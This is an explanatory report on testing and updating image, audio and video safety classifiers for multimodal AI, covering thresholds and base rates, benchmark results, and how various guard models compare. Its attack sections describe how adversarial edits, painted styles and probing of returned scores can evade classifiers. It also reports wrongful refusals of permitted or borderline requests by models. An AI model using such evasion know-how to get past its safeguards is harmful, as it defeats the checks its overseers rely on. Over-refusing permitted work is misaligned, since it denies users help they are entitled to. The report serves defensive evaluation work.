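# Testing and Updating the Image, Audio and Video Classifiers That Guard Multimodal AI

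## What does a content classifier do in a multimodal AI system?

A multimodal AI system takes in and produces more than one kind of material, such as text, images, audio and video. Its developer normally has a content policy that sets out what the system may not handle or produce, such as sexual images of children or instructions for making a weapon. A content classifier is a model that runs alongside the one answering the user and scores inputs or outputs for violations of that policy. Some classifiers return only a number for each forbidden category. Others, called guard models, are built on a language model or a vision-language model, which processes images as well as text. They take the policy as written text and return a verdict.

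### One request, from upload to answer

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of some bottles under a sink and asks aloud what happens if you mix them. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has described the kinds of checks that such a request can go through. Those descriptions come from documents for different products, so the route described here is a composite.

When a user uploads a photograph, OpenAI first checks it for child sexual abuse material. It compares the file's hash, a digital fingerprint, with the hashes of known abusive images. It also runs a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety organisation, because a new abusive image has no hash on record.

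For the spoken question, OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), which covers that model's risks and safeguards, describes a simple method of transcribing the speech and running the existing text classifier on the transcript. The newer voice models in OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) listen and speak at once, with no clear end to the user's turn, so the checks run during the conversation.

Some breaches arise only when inputs are combined. *OMNIGUARD* (Zhu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the words "I want to fly" beside a picture of a person on a rooftop. Each is harmless alone, but together they may indicate suicidal intent. A classifier that receives only the picture or only the words cannot detect this. The safeguards in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* therefore include joint analysis of the uploaded image and the prompt.

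The model then answers or declines to, and the system runs separate checks on the answer. OpenAI runs a final check on a generated image before the user sees it. In Sora 2, it screens video frames and audio transcripts. For GPT-4o's speech, it ran the text classifier over a transcript of the output and added a second classifier that compared the voice with the preset one.

When a classifier flags content in GPT-Live, the system can steer or interrupt the response, play a spoken safety message, show support resources as text or, in higher-risk cases, end the call. Speech is harder to withhold than an image because the user may hear the first half of a sentence before the classifier flags it.

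### Why developers do not rely on refusals alone

Developers also train the answering model itself to refuse. Zhu and colleagues argue that this training takes time and computing power, can weaken the model's reasoning, and still leaves the model open to low-effort jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to get a model past its rules. Fixing a fault afterwards means expensive retraining, whereas a developer can replace a separate guard without changing the answering model. Zhu and colleagues are promoting their own guard model, so their claims call for some caution, but they seem right that a separate guard is easier to maintain.

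Some failures happen without a request that the model could refuse. While testing GPT-4o, OpenAI saw rare instances in which the model unintentionally imitated the user's voice. A classifier on the output could still detect the wrong voice and cut off the audio.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025), which covers image generation, partly shows how much each layer contributes. OpenAI automatically replayed thousands of conversations in which human testers had tried to defeat the safeguards. With only the blocking of prompts and outputs, 95.5% of results were safe, and the system wrongly refused 5.9% of permitted requests. Adding the chat model's own refusals raised the safe share to 97.1% but more than doubled wrongful refusals, to 14.4%. OpenAI did not report refusals without blocking in this comparison, so it cannot show how much the classifiers add to a model that already refuses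 well.

OpenAI tested Images 2.5 with prompts written to produce violating images. For the variant it calls Sunburst, 77.0% of prompts produced a harmless picture, the moderation layers blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% produced a violating image that would have reached the user. For sexual content, 10.4% of prompts produced a harmless picture, the moderation layers blocked 89.1%, and 0.52% would have reached the user as violating images. In that category, nearly all of the measured protection came from blocking rather than from the image model's tendency to draw something harmless.

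### Scores, thresholds and the base rate

Most classifiers produce a score and then a verdict. Hive's *CSAM Detection*, the documentation for a commercial classifier for child sexual abuse material, describes a score between 0 and 1 for each class. The model in OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) returns a score and a yes-or-no flag for each of 13 categories, but only six apply to images. Hate, harassment and illicit advice are text-only categories, so the model does not score the visual content of a hateful cartoon for hate.

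The threshold is the score above which the operator treats an item as flagged. A score of 0.8 need not mean that 80% of such items break the policy; it may only rank them above items at 0.7. What the threshold does in practice has to come from counting, and four quantities do most of the work:

- Recall, also called the true positive rate, is the share of violating items that the classifier flags.
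- The false positive rate is the share of permitted items that it flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that really violate the policy.
- The base rate is the share of all traffic that violates the policy.

The false positive rate is the share of permitted items that a classifier flags. It is easily confused with the share of flags that are wrong, which can be much higher when violations are rare. Suppose 0.1% of 1,000,000 images violate the policy, so 1,000 are violating and 999,000 are permitted. A classifier with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate correctly flags 950 violating images and wrongly flags 9,990 permitted ones. Only 950 of its 10,940 flags are correct, a precision of about 8.7%. More than nine flags in ten are therefore wrong, even though most people would call a classifier with that recall and false positive rate accurate.

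The general formula is:

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

If half of the images violated the policy, the same classifier would have a precision of 99%. Research test sets often contain a large share of violating items, because a set with one violation per thousand items would have to be huge to measure recall. Precision measured on such a set does not carry over to ordinary traffic. In OpenAI's internal tests on English conversations, GPT-4o's voice classifier had a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 1.0. If, for illustration, half of the test items were real deviations from the approved voice, the false positive rate would be about 4%. With that false positive rate, precision would fall to roughly 2% in use if one item in a thousand were a real deviation.

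Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. The middle row below is the example just given, and the other rows use invented but plausible values for the same million images.

| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Caught | Missed | Wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 80% | 0.1% | 800 | 200 | 999 | 44.5% |
| Original | 95% | 1% | 950 | 50 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
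| Lower | 99% | 5% | 990 | 10 | 49,950 | 1.9% |

The lower threshold catches 40 more violating images than the original but wrongly flags another 39,960 permitted ones, or 999 for each extra catch. Whether that is acceptable depends on the harm and on what happens after a flag. *SAFEVISION* (Xu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes the two risks as letting harmful material through and annoying users by removing acceptable material. If a flag only sends an image to a human reviewer, low precision adds to the reviewer's work and exposes them to some disturbing pictures. If a flag ends a call or suspends an account, low precision is much harder to defend. An operator can reasonably set several thresholds on the same score and reserve the most severe action for the highest.

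A better model can reduce false flags without missing more harmful content, which changing the threshold cannot do. Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* reports the company's finding that its classifier for child sexual abuse material, released in late 2026, could cut the number of images for review by 48% while identifying roughly as many abusive ones. That would make its precision a little under twice as high. In a test on production images, according to El Observador's *OpenAI lanza una herramienta gratuita para detectar material de abuso infantil*, human reviewers confirmed 72% of the flags as previously unknown abuse material. Both figures are OpenAI's own measurements, and the 72% does not measure recall, because reviewers who look only at flagged images cannot count the abusive ones the classifier missed.

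### Attacks, and the other ways to fail

Some users try to fool the classifier with adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered, usually slightly, so that a model misjudges them. For an image, the attacker typically computes a small change to the pixel values. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses "evasion" for any such attack on a deployed model's predictions. Because it matters which kind of error an attacker causes in a content classifier, this report uses "evasion" only for attacks that make violating content pass as permitted, and "false-alarm attack" for those that make permitted content trigger a flag.

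Attackers have an obvious reason to evade a classifier, but some may also want to cause false alarms, since a flag can get a user penalized. Business Standard reports that when OpenAI's systems flag an attempt to obtain child abuse material, ChatGPT removes the conversation and suspends the user for 24 hours, and repeat violations can lead to account closure and a report to the police. An attacker who could get a victim to upload a doctored but innocent-looking picture might try to trigger similar penalties against that person. A large number of false alarms could also overwhelm human reviewers, who in the worked example already receive more than ten wrong flags for every correct one.

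Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attacker has the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output, and can calculate which changes to an input will alter the score. A black-box attacker doesn't have the weights and must learn about the model from the outside, often by submitting inputs and watching the results. Vassilev and colleagues use a broader definition, in which a white-box attacker also knows the training data and architecture, and a range of "gray-box" attackers falls between the two extremes. They consider black-box attacks the most practical, but white-box tests are still worth running because they probe the worst case.

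Black-box access can provide more or less information about a classifier. A chat product may show only whether it blocked an image. OpenAI's moderation service returns a score for each category. Developers need these scores to set thresholds, but the scores would also let an attacker see whether the last alteration helped.

It helps to distinguish three causes of a classifier's mistakes: ordinary error, distribution shift and deliberate attack. In ordinary error, the content resembles the training data and nobody is trying to fool the classifier, but it still gets some items wrong, as with the 50 missed images and 9,990 false flags in the worked example. Vassilev and colleagues explicitly exclude this kind of inaccuracy from their taxonomy of attacks. Distribution shift means that the content has changed in kind from the training data, again without anyone trying to fool the classifier. A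 new image generator with an unfamiliar style or a new type of phone microphone could cause it. In a deliberate attack, somebody has searched for an input that the classifier gets wrong.

OpenAI faced the problem of shift, where real inputs differ from test inputs, when it tested GPT-4o. It had produced many of its spoken test questions by converting text to speech, and it warned that real users bring intonation, background noise and cross-talk that synthetic speech may lack. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks platform policies, reproduces a passage from the GPT-4o system card that mentions anecdotal evidence that poor audio, background noise and echoes made the model's safety behaviour less reliable. That evidence concerns the whole model, not a classifier in isolation, but it illustrates how hard it can be to tell from a single recording whether an echo comes from the user's room or was added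 deliberately to get around the safeguards.

A classifier with 95% recall on ordinary traffic will miss about one violating image in twenty. That rate cannot be relied on against a person who can keep trying, because they need to find only one alteration that works and can then reuse it. More training data of the same kind may reduce ordinary errors, and newly labelled examples may restore accuracy after the traffic changes, but neither shows that the classifier will withstand a deliberate search for its weak points.

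### The two tasks of validation

Validating a classifier means showing that it works well enough on ordinary content and under attack, at a threshold the operator can accept. It also means showing that each new version is no worse than the last. This comparison needs its own tests, because a new version can have higher recall overall and still miss a kind of image that the old one caught.

The Images 2.5 card shows both tasks, but for a whole system rather than its classifiers alone. On the same fixed set of hostile prompts, the older Images 2.0 would have shown a violating image 1.64% of the time, against 1.09% for Sunburst and 1.41% for the other new variant, Flare. OpenAI compared the versions with McNemar's test, which uses only the prompts where two versions had different outcomes and tests whether those differences favor one version more than chance would explain. None of the differences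 in violating images shown reached the usual 5% level of significance. For prompts about wrongdoing, both new variants did slightly worse than the old system, at 2.86% and 3.27%, up from 2.45%. OpenAI accurately describes its minor regressions as not statistically significant, but that does not show that nothing got worse. The three percentages are consistent with seven, eight and six failures in 245 prompts, and a test of that size could easily miss a small real decline.

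A whole-system result can also give a wrong impression of the classifier. Among the prompts that did not end in a harmless picture, the moderation layers blocked about 93.4% in Images 2.0 and 93.2% in Flare. Flare's lower overall failure rate therefore seems to come more from its image model producing fewer violating pictures than from better blocking. The blocked share rose to about 95.3% in Sunburst.

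The choice of test items can also bias the comparison. For GPT-Live, OpenAI built its tests around cases in which the previous voice models had not yet given ideal responses. This is a sensible way to check whether known faults are gone, but a poor way to find new ones, because the set mostly leaves out the cases that the old version handled well, which are the only ones on which a new version can do worse. The GPT-Live tests scored the model's answers, not a classifier's verdicts, but a classifier team that collects only its past mistakes will have the same problem.

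## How do image classifiers work, and how accurate are they on ordinary content?

Operators screen images with four main designs. Fingerprint matching looks for copies of known images. A fixed-category network learns from labelled pictures to recognise a set list of forbidden things. Other classifiers add a small scoring part to CLIP, a model that links images with text. A guard model checks the image against a written policy. Accuracy differs a lot between these designs. It also depends on whether the images are photographs or AI-generated, and whether the harm lies in the image alone.

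### Matching fingerprints of known images

An exact hash changes completely when anyone alters a single pixel, so it finds only identical files. A perceptual hash changes little when someone resizes or recompresses the picture. In one simple version, software shrinks the image to a grid of 8 by 8 grey squares, then writes 1 for each square brighter than the average and 0 for the rest, which gives a 64-digit fingerprint. The software compares this with each fingerprint on its list and reports a match if only a few digits differ, say five or fewer.

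Matching fingerprints against the list is fast and takes little compute, and a match is easy to interpret because people have already judged the images on the list. Allowing a larger difference between fingerprints finds more heavily edited copies but also matches more unrelated pictures. It doesn't help detect new images, which have no fingerprint on the list.

### Networks with fixed categories

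A fixed-category network passes an image's pixels through many layers of learned filters, and its last layer produces one score per category. During training, developers compare those scores with the correct labels and adjust the network's weights to reduce the error. One example is NudeNet, an open-source nudity detector. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports that its developers built NudeNet on Xception, an image-recognition network, and trained it on 160,000 labelled images.

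A classifier's categories are part of its network, so adding one means collecting new labelled images and training again. In tests by Xu and colleagues, who developed the guard model SafeVision, NudeNet took only 0.034 seconds per image but scored zero on image sets showing weapons, cigarettes and violence, because it has no output for any of these.

### Classifiers built on CLIP

CLIP has two encoders, one for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers called a vector. Training on 400 million image-text pairs moved the vectors of matching images and texts close together. A developer can leave CLIP unchanged and train only a small classifier on top of it, which takes far less labelled data than training a whole network.

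The simplest addition is a linear probe:

score = σ(w · v + b)

Here v is the image's vector, w is a list of learned weights, b is a learned constant and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. NSFW_Detector, which the data provider LAION has used to flag sexual images in its collections, works this way. Q16, another open-source classifier, instead compares the image's vector with two learned text vectors, one for morally positive content and one for morally negative. The safety filter for the image generator Stable Diffusion uses CLIP to check images against 20 sensitive concepts, such as "nude". Adding a category still requires training data, but the developer can train another small probe and leave the rest unchanged.

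### Guard models that take a written policy

Google describes a guard model of 4 billion parameters in *ShieldGemma 2* (2025). The operator supplies an image, the text of one policy and an instruction to answer "Yes" or "No" to whether the image violates it. The software then converts the model's probabilities for those two words into a score:

score = (P(Yes)^(1/T) + α) ÷ (P(Yes)^(1/T) + P(No)^(1/T) + 2α)

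The settings T and α control how extreme the scores are. With T = 1 and α = 0, probabilities of 0.6 for "Yes" and 0.2 for "No" give a score of 0.75. Raising α to 0.1 lowers the score to 0.70, closer to the undecided value of 0.5. The operator can then set a threshold as with any other classifier.

Each request carries one policy, so checking an image against three policies takes three requests, although the software can reuse its work on the image. Operators can write their own policies, but Google trained ShieldGemma 2 specifically on only three: sexually explicit, dangerous and violent content. Another Google model, Gemini 2 Flash, produced most of the labels, which saved a lot of human annotation, but ShieldGemma 2 may well have learned some of Gemini's mistakes.

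*LlavaGuard* (Helff, Friedrich and colleagues, 2024) instead used human experts, whose labels give each image a safety rating, a category and a reason. The resulting guard models range from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Meta designed Llama Guard 3 Vision (Chi, Karn and colleagues, 2024) for conversations about images, so it classifies either the user's image and text together or the assistant's text response. Several comparisons test it on images alone, which doesn't measure its main use.

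SafeVision can return a label alone or a label with an explanation. The operator can add a category by putting its definition in the prompt, preferably with a few examples written as text. Xu and colleagues tried this on eight new categories, including gambling and cults. The 8-billion-parameter version did about as well as general vision-language models, but the 2-billion-parameter version tended to keep using the categories from its training.

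### Speed and cost

Xu and colleagues measured the average time per image over 1,000 images:

| Classifier | Design | Seconds per image | To add a category |
|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | Fixed categories | 0.034 | Label images and retrain |
| NSFW_Detector | CLIP with a probe | 0.096 | Train a new probe |
| Q16 | CLIP with learned text vectors | 0.562 | Train new text vectors |
| SafeVision 8B, label only | Guard model | 0.065 | Rewrite the policy |
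| SafeVision 8B, with explanation | Guard model | 0.313 | Rewrite the policy |
| Llama Guard 3 11B | Guard model | 0.417 | Rewrite the policy |
| LlavaGuard 34B | Guard model | 2.184 | Rewrite the policy |
| GPT-4o | General model | 5.011 | Rewrite the prompt |

Surprisingly, an 8-billion-parameter model ran faster than two small CLIP classifiers. Xu and colleagues credit faster inference software and a change that lets the model write each category name as a single token, the unit in which a language model produces text. The token change alone cut the time by 18.2%. The older classifiers probably were not optimized in the same way, so the table reflects differences in implementation as much as in design.

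Explanations take longer because the model has to write more tokens. *SingGuard* (2026) describes a compromise in which the guard model first labels the image safe or unsafe, then moves on to slower reasoning only if its confidence in that label is low.

Qu and colleagues paid about $20 and waited 50 minutes to classify 1,000 images with GPT-4V, an earlier OpenAI model. At that rate, a million images would cost $20,000 and take almost 35 days if processed one after another. Prices and models have changed since, but an operator with heavy traffic still has a strong reason to screen images with a small model first.

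### UnsafeBench

Qu and colleagues compared several of these designs on the same images. In the final version of *UnsafeBench* (2025), they took 11 categories from OpenAI's content policy for its image generator DALL·E: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking content, illegal activity, deception, politics, health and spam. They turned these into 158 search terms, which they used to find real-world images in LAION-5B, a collection gathered from web pages, and AI-generated images in Lexica, a public gallery.

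The searches produced 12,932 images. Two of the researchers labelled each one, and a third helped settle disagreements. They discarded 2,786 images they could not classify, which left 10,146, of which 6,098 were safe and 4,048 unsafe. The researchers' agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.697, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. That is fairly good, but some of a classifier's "errors" are images on which careful people disagree.

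About 40% of the set's images are unsafe, so measured precision is much higher than it would be in ordinary traffic, where violations are rare. But the safe images also came from searches for unsafe material, so they are probably harder to recognize as safe than everyday photographs.

The study reports F1, a single number that combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

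F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. The researchers tested five conventional classifiers (NudeNet and four based on CLIP) and three vision-language models (GPT-4V, LLaVA and InstructBLIP). They gave each vision-language model three differently worded prompts and took the majority verdict.

GPT-4V had the highest or joint-highest F1 in nine of the 11 categories. Its F1 was 0.709 overall, 0.847 for sexual content and 0.839 for shocking content. The main weakness of the conventional classifiers was limited coverage. Q16 handled nine categories but not sexual content, while NudeNet handled only sexual content. Researchers often run the two together and flag an image if either does. This combination had an F1 of 0.665 on the categories they cover.

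GPT-4V's score depended on the wording of the prompt. It scored 0.61 when the prompt asked only whether the image was safe, 0.68 when the prompt included the category definitions, and 0.71 when the prompt also told the model to forget its own definition of unsafe images.

All the classifiers that covered hate did poorly on it. Q16 had the best F1, 0.533, followed by GPT-4V at 0.423. GPT-4V scored lower because it wrongly flagged 42.5% of the safe images, against 16.6% for Q16, but it missed only 14.4% of hateful images, while Q16 missed 30.6%. An operator who sends flagged images to human reviewers might therefore prefer GPT-4V, and one who blocks them automatically might prefer Q16. There were 58 hateful images that both classifiers missed, including some with neo-Nazi tattoos and a well-known antisemitic meme.

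### Photographs and generated images

AI-generated images lowered the accuracy of some classifiers and raised that of others. Sexual content gives the cleanest comparison because seven of the eight classifiers cover it:

| Classifier | Images used to train it as a classifier | F1, real-world | F1, AI-generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion filter | Not listed | 0.833 | 0.727 |
| NSFW_Detector | Real-world | 0.783 | 0.678 |
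| NudeNet | Real-world | 0.650 | 0.596 |
| MultiHeaded (CLIP) | AI-generated | 0.692 | 0.815 |
| GPT-4V | None (general model) | 0.866 | 0.827 |
| InstructBLIP | None (general model) | 0.796 | 0.757 |
| LLaVA | None (general model) | 0.674 | 0.866 |

The two classifiers known to have been trained only on real-world images lost accuracy, while the one trained on generated images gained. This fits Qu and colleagues' preferred explanation, a distribution shift between training and test images, but does not explain why LLaVA improved so much. The real-world and generated sets also contain different subjects and different shares of unsafe images, and either difference could change F1 even if a classifier handles both kinds of image equally well.

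Qu and colleagues grouped the misclassified images by similarity. Two features stood out among the generated ones, a painted style in images of nudity or violence and a grid layout of four or nine small pictures. The researchers then took real unsafe images that the classifiers had flagged correctly, repainted them in an oil-painting style at six strengths and rearranged them into three sizes of grid. NudeNet, NSFW_Detector and Q16 generally became less accurate as the style grew stronger or the grid finer. This test is better evidence than the comparison of collections because the underlying content stayed the same, but after quality checks the test used only 17 original images.

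UnsafeBench also reports results for classifiers trained on 80% of its images and tested on the rest. Linear probes on CLIP scored 0.859, slightly above a version of LLaVA trained on the same data, at 0.844. On SMID, an outside collection of images, the probes scored only 0.365. The trained LLaVA averaged 0.836 across five outside collections, just ahead of GPT-4V at 0.830. A simple classifier can therefore score well on held-out images from its own dataset and still fail on images from another dataset.

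These errors can affect research on image generators. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) generated ten images per prompt and counted the unsafe ones with the moderation service that agreed best with human labels. But if such a service misses painted nudity, a generator that favours painted styles will appear safer than it is.

### More recent results

UnsafeBench is still used, including as one of four tests in *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), but later scores are hard to compare with the original ones. Qu and colleagues reported F1, while Xu and colleagues report accuracy, the share of all images classified correctly. SafeVision's accuracy on UnsafeBench was 71.4%, GPT-4o's 70.3%, LlavaGuard's 61.6% and Llama Guard 3's 48.4%. Labelling every image in the full dataset safe would be correct about 60% of the time.

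SafeVision's lead over GPT-4o was also much larger on the SafeVision team's own two datasets (8.6 and 15.5 percentage points) than on UnsafeBench, which a different team built (1.1 points). One of the SafeVision team's datasets came from the same collection process as the model's training data, which probably accounts for some of the difference.

Training a model for moderation doesn't always help when policies vary. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) compares models under five different policies. LlavaGuard 7B scored 44.2 overall, ShieldGemma 2 scored 27.5, and Llama Guard scored 22.7. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general model without moderation training, scored 48.7, less than a point below the best guard model developed for the study.

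### What developers publish about their own filters

Google's figures for ShieldGemma 2 are unusually complete, because they include the precision, the recall and the share of violating images in the test. Together these allow a reader to work out the false positive rate, which Google does not give for this test:

| Policy | Precision | Recall | Violating share of test | Implied false positive rate |
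|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexually explicit | 87.6% | 89.7% | 39% | 8.1% |
| Dangerous | 95.6% | 91.9% | 67% | 8.6% |
| Violent | 80.3% | 90.4% | 32% | 10.4% |

If one image in a thousand broke the policy and these rates stayed the same, about 1% of flags would be correct under each of the three policies. The actual share might be higher, since ordinary permitted images are likely to be easier to classify than the ones in the test.

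In other ways the test favoured the model. Google generated the roughly 500 test images per policy with an internal process much like the one that produced some of the training images. It also reports results at the "optimal" threshold, whereas an operator must choose a threshold before the traffic arrives. The advantage from the threshold seems small, because using the model's plain "Yes" or "No" instead lowered F1 by only 0.8%.

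ShieldGemma 2 did worse on sexual content in Google's external test, for which the team relabelled 603 images from UnsafeBench under its own policies. Its F1 was 64.2%, compared with 88.6% on the internal set, though it still beat LlavaGuard, GPT-4o mini and the untuned Gemma 3. Relabelling left so few dangerous or violent images that *ShieldGemma 2* mainly reports false positive rates for those policies, 11.3% for dangerous content and 4.1% for violence.

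The same test shows that measured accuracy depends on whose policy supplies the labels. When LlavaGuard used its own policy, it flagged 87% of the images that Google considered permissible under the violence policy. With Google's policy in the prompt, it flagged about 60%. Some of the apparent errors were therefore disagreements about what counts as violent, but most remained after the change.

The figures described earlier from OpenAI's 2025 and 2026 system cards for image generation measure how often a violating image gets past several safeguards working together. This is arguably what matters most to the public, but it doesn't show the image classifier's own recall or false positive rate. An outside developer could not use those cards to predict how well the classifier would work with a different image model. Meta's published claim of strong performance for Llama Guard 3 Vision rests on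 internal benchmarks, which outsiders cannot rerun.

### When a harmless image and harmless text become harmful together

ShieldGemma 2 judges single images, and Google explicitly excludes conversations and harm that arises from words overlaid on a picture from its scope. But a harmless photograph and a harmless sentence can together form a dangerous request, as in the earlier example of a person on a rooftop. Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues at Apple studied this problem in *VLSU* (2026), using 8,187 pairs of images and English text in 15 categories of harm.

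A language model first suggested subjects for images, such as the roof of a tall building. Real photographs of those subjects were then retrieved, and duplicates were removed using perceptual hashing. A multimodal model wrote a query to go with each photograph. Human annotators labelled the image alone, the query alone and the pair as safe, borderline or unsafe, with three expert annotations per pair.

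Three labels for each of three judgements allow 27 combinations, but only 17 occurred. For instance, clearly unsafe text never formed a safe pair with any image. The full set has 2,186 safe pairs, 3,312 borderline and 2,689 unsafe.

The borderline label covers content that touches on a harmful subject without promoting harm, often to educate or inform. For example, a model should help a user who shares a chemistry textbook page and asks what the mixtures could create, but not one who shares the same page and asks how to make poison. A classifier with only two labels has to group the first request with either clearly harmless or clearly harmful ones.

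Palaskar and colleagues asked 17 vision-language models to classify the image-text pairs. When the image, the text and the pair were all unsafe, the models they examined in detail were correct about 90% of the time. When the image and text were each safe but the pair was unsafe, accuracy fell to between roughly 20% and 55%. Random guessing among three labels would give 33%, so some models did worse than chance on the cases that separate image and text checks would miss.

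In the main error analysis, 34% of the mistakes on image-text pairs came after the model had correctly classified the image and the text separately. Better image recognition would not fix these mistakes. The models also tended to make the opposite mistake, treating a pair as unsafe because one part was, even when the question was about history.

With borderline pairs counted as safe, GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 tied for the best F1, at 74.6%. Individual annotators averaged 91.0% against the majority label, though this figure is somewhat inflated because each annotator's own vote counted toward the majority. Prompting GPT-4o to examine the image, then the text, then the combination raised its three-label F1 from 45.8% to 54.4%, but the same approach made almost no difference to the stronger Gemini models. All of these are general models from 2025 or earlier, so the results are only indirect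 evidence about dedicated guard models or newer systems.

The researchers also tested whether models would answer or refuse. When the instruction stressed harmlessness, Gemini 1.5 refused 90.8% of unsafe pairs but also 62.4% of borderline ones. When it stressed helpfulness, refusals fell to 10.4% for borderline pairs and 53.9% for unsafe ones. This looks like the familiar effect of moving a threshold. Qwen2.5-VL-32B, however, did worse on both kinds of pairs with the helpfulness instruction. It refused fewer unsafe pairs (57.5%, down from 71.2%) and more borderline ones (30.7%, up from 23.4%).

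## How do audio and video classifiers work, and what do they miss?

The easiest way to screen speech is to transcribe it and run a text classifier on the transcript. The easiest way to screen video is to run an image classifier on some of the frames. Both methods let a developer reuse existing classifiers, but both discard part of the recording before any classifier scores it, which leads to many of the misses described below.

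### What a transcript leaves out

A transcript contains the words of a recording and very little else. "You have a lovely family" can be a compliment or a threat depending on the tone, which a transcript leaves out. It also doesn't show who is speaking, whether the voice is a child's, or whether the voice imitates a real person. Background sounds are usually lost as well, and a clip of gunfire without speech may produce no text at all. Speech recognition also makes mistakes, which can remove a word the text classifier needs to detect harmful content.

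A developer can instead classify the sound itself. An encoder turns the recording into a vector, much as an image encoder does with a picture, and a small network scores each category. This preserves information about the speaker's voice and background sounds, but it requires labelled recordings, and most safety datasets contain only text. The developer can also prompt an audio-language model, which processes sound and text together, to judge the recording.

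*AudioGuard* (Kang, Fang and Li, 2026) combines a transcript classifier with a sound classifier and compares the result with audio-language models. Its threat categories come from the published policies of more than 20 audio platforms, including Spotify, Zoom and Discord. The categories cover harmful sounds without speech, imitation of public figures, spoken words that break a policy, and combinations of voice and words, such as a child's voice with sexual content.

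Their system has two parts that can run at the same time. SoundGuard puts a small trained network on top of an existing speaker-recognition encoder. It scores the recording for the voices of more than 6,000 public figures, for a child's voice, and for sounds such as gunfire, crashes and screams of distress. ContentGuard transcribes the speech with OpenAI's Whisper model and passes the text to a fine-tuned version of Google's Gemma 3, which labels it safe or assigns it one of 15 categories, such as fraud or self-harm.

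The operator then writes rules that combine the scores. A simple one might be:

block if (child's voice ≥ 0.5) and (sexual content ≥ 0.5)

An adult saying the same words would not trigger this rule. The operator can change a rule or a threshold without retraining either part, but a rule that needs two detections fails if either one fails. If each part caught 90% of the cases and their misses were independent, the rule would catch only 81%.

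SoundGuard's labels show whose voice a recording resembles, not whether the recording is genuine, so a real interview with a politician and a cloned one could get the same label. A phone scammer might instead clone the voice of somebody's mother, which would match nobody on the list.

### How well AudioGuard did

Kang and colleagues built a test set, AudioSafetyBench, with 13,535 English recordings and translations of some of them into 16 other languages. They cloned public figures' voices, generated speech in children's voices, and collected sound effects. Three annotators checked the recordings, and the researchers kept only those on which all three agreed. The part that tests spoken content has 4,275 unsafe English items and 4,275 harmless ones that contain misleading cues, such as sensitive words in an educational setting.

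AudioSafetyBench includes unsafe recordings only if ordinary transcript moderation failed to flag them. The benchmark is therefore useful for finding what transcript moderation misses, but poorly suited to estimating how often it misses unsafe audio.

On the speech recordings, a system had to judge the content correctly and also identify the speaker as a particular public figure, a child or an unknown person:

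| System | Content correct | Speaker correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| AudioGuard | 93.6% | 83.2% | 83.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 93.4% | 35.7% | 35.7% |
| GPT-Audio | 84.6% | 28.9% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 82.4% | 24.5% | 24.5% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 52.3% | 23.5% | 23.5% |

Gemini 3 judged the content about as well as AudioGuard, so nearly all of AudioGuard's lead over it came from identifying speakers. That comparison was uneven because SoundGuard had been trained on a fixed list of public figures, to which the researchers had added missing names, while the general models had to name a person from the voice alone. A model that its developer had trained not to name people from their voices would also have scored lower.

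There are also reasons to doubt the exact figures. The last two columns match for every system, which would mean that no system identified a speaker correctly while misjudging the content. That is hard to believe of Audio Flamingo 3, which misjudged the content of almost half the recordings. On another part of the test, made with the voice generator ElevenLabs, AudioGuard scored 89.0% for both judgements together but only 79.0% for the speaker alone, which is impossible under the scoring rule.

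AudioGuard led Gemini 3 by an average of four percentage points across four benchmarks from other teams, compared with 47.5 points on its own speech recordings. It took 1.4 seconds per recording and Gemini 3 took 3.2, although Gemini 3's time includes sending data over the internet. Adding background noise lowered AudioGuard's joint score on speech from 83.2% to 79.3%.

Two of Kang and colleagues' smaller experiments are useful to anyone building a transcript classifier. In the first, they converted some training text to speech and back so that the text classifier would learn from realistic transcription errors. Its accuracy on the speech recordings rose from 90.2% to 93.6%. In the second, they trained the classifier only on English and tested it in 17 languages. It outperformed the untrained model in all 17, but its F1 was 0.862 in English and 0.562 in Hindi. They describe this as strong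 transfer, which seems generous for a classifier that an operator might use in both languages.

### Filters on generated speech

OpenAI reported near-perfect precision and recall for GPT-4o's voice filter. These figures look better than any in the table, but the filter has a much narrower task. It only has to detect when the output departs from the preset voice, not identify whom it sounds like. A product with a few preset voices can use this method, but a voice-cloning service can't because its customers are supposed to supply new voices. The figures also exclude OpenAI's separate check of the transcript.

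Many tests of audio classifiers use generated speech, which may make the tests too easy. OmniGuard, a guard model that Zhu and colleagues developed for text, images, video and audio, had an F1 of 87.8% on written prompts that the team converted to speech, but only 43.7% on MuTox, a collection of real speech labelled for toxicity. GPT-4o had a similar gap, with 81.6% on the converted prompts and 38.7% on MuTox. Some of the difference may come from the share of violating items in each set, since F1 tends to fall when violations are rarer. Even so, a good score on generated speech is weak evidence that a classifier works well on real speech.

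### Requests that only sound harmful

A classifier that ignores background sound can also raise false alarms. If someone asks how to get past the guards without being heard while the music and effects of a video game play behind them, they are probably asking about the game, but the words alone could come from a burglar.

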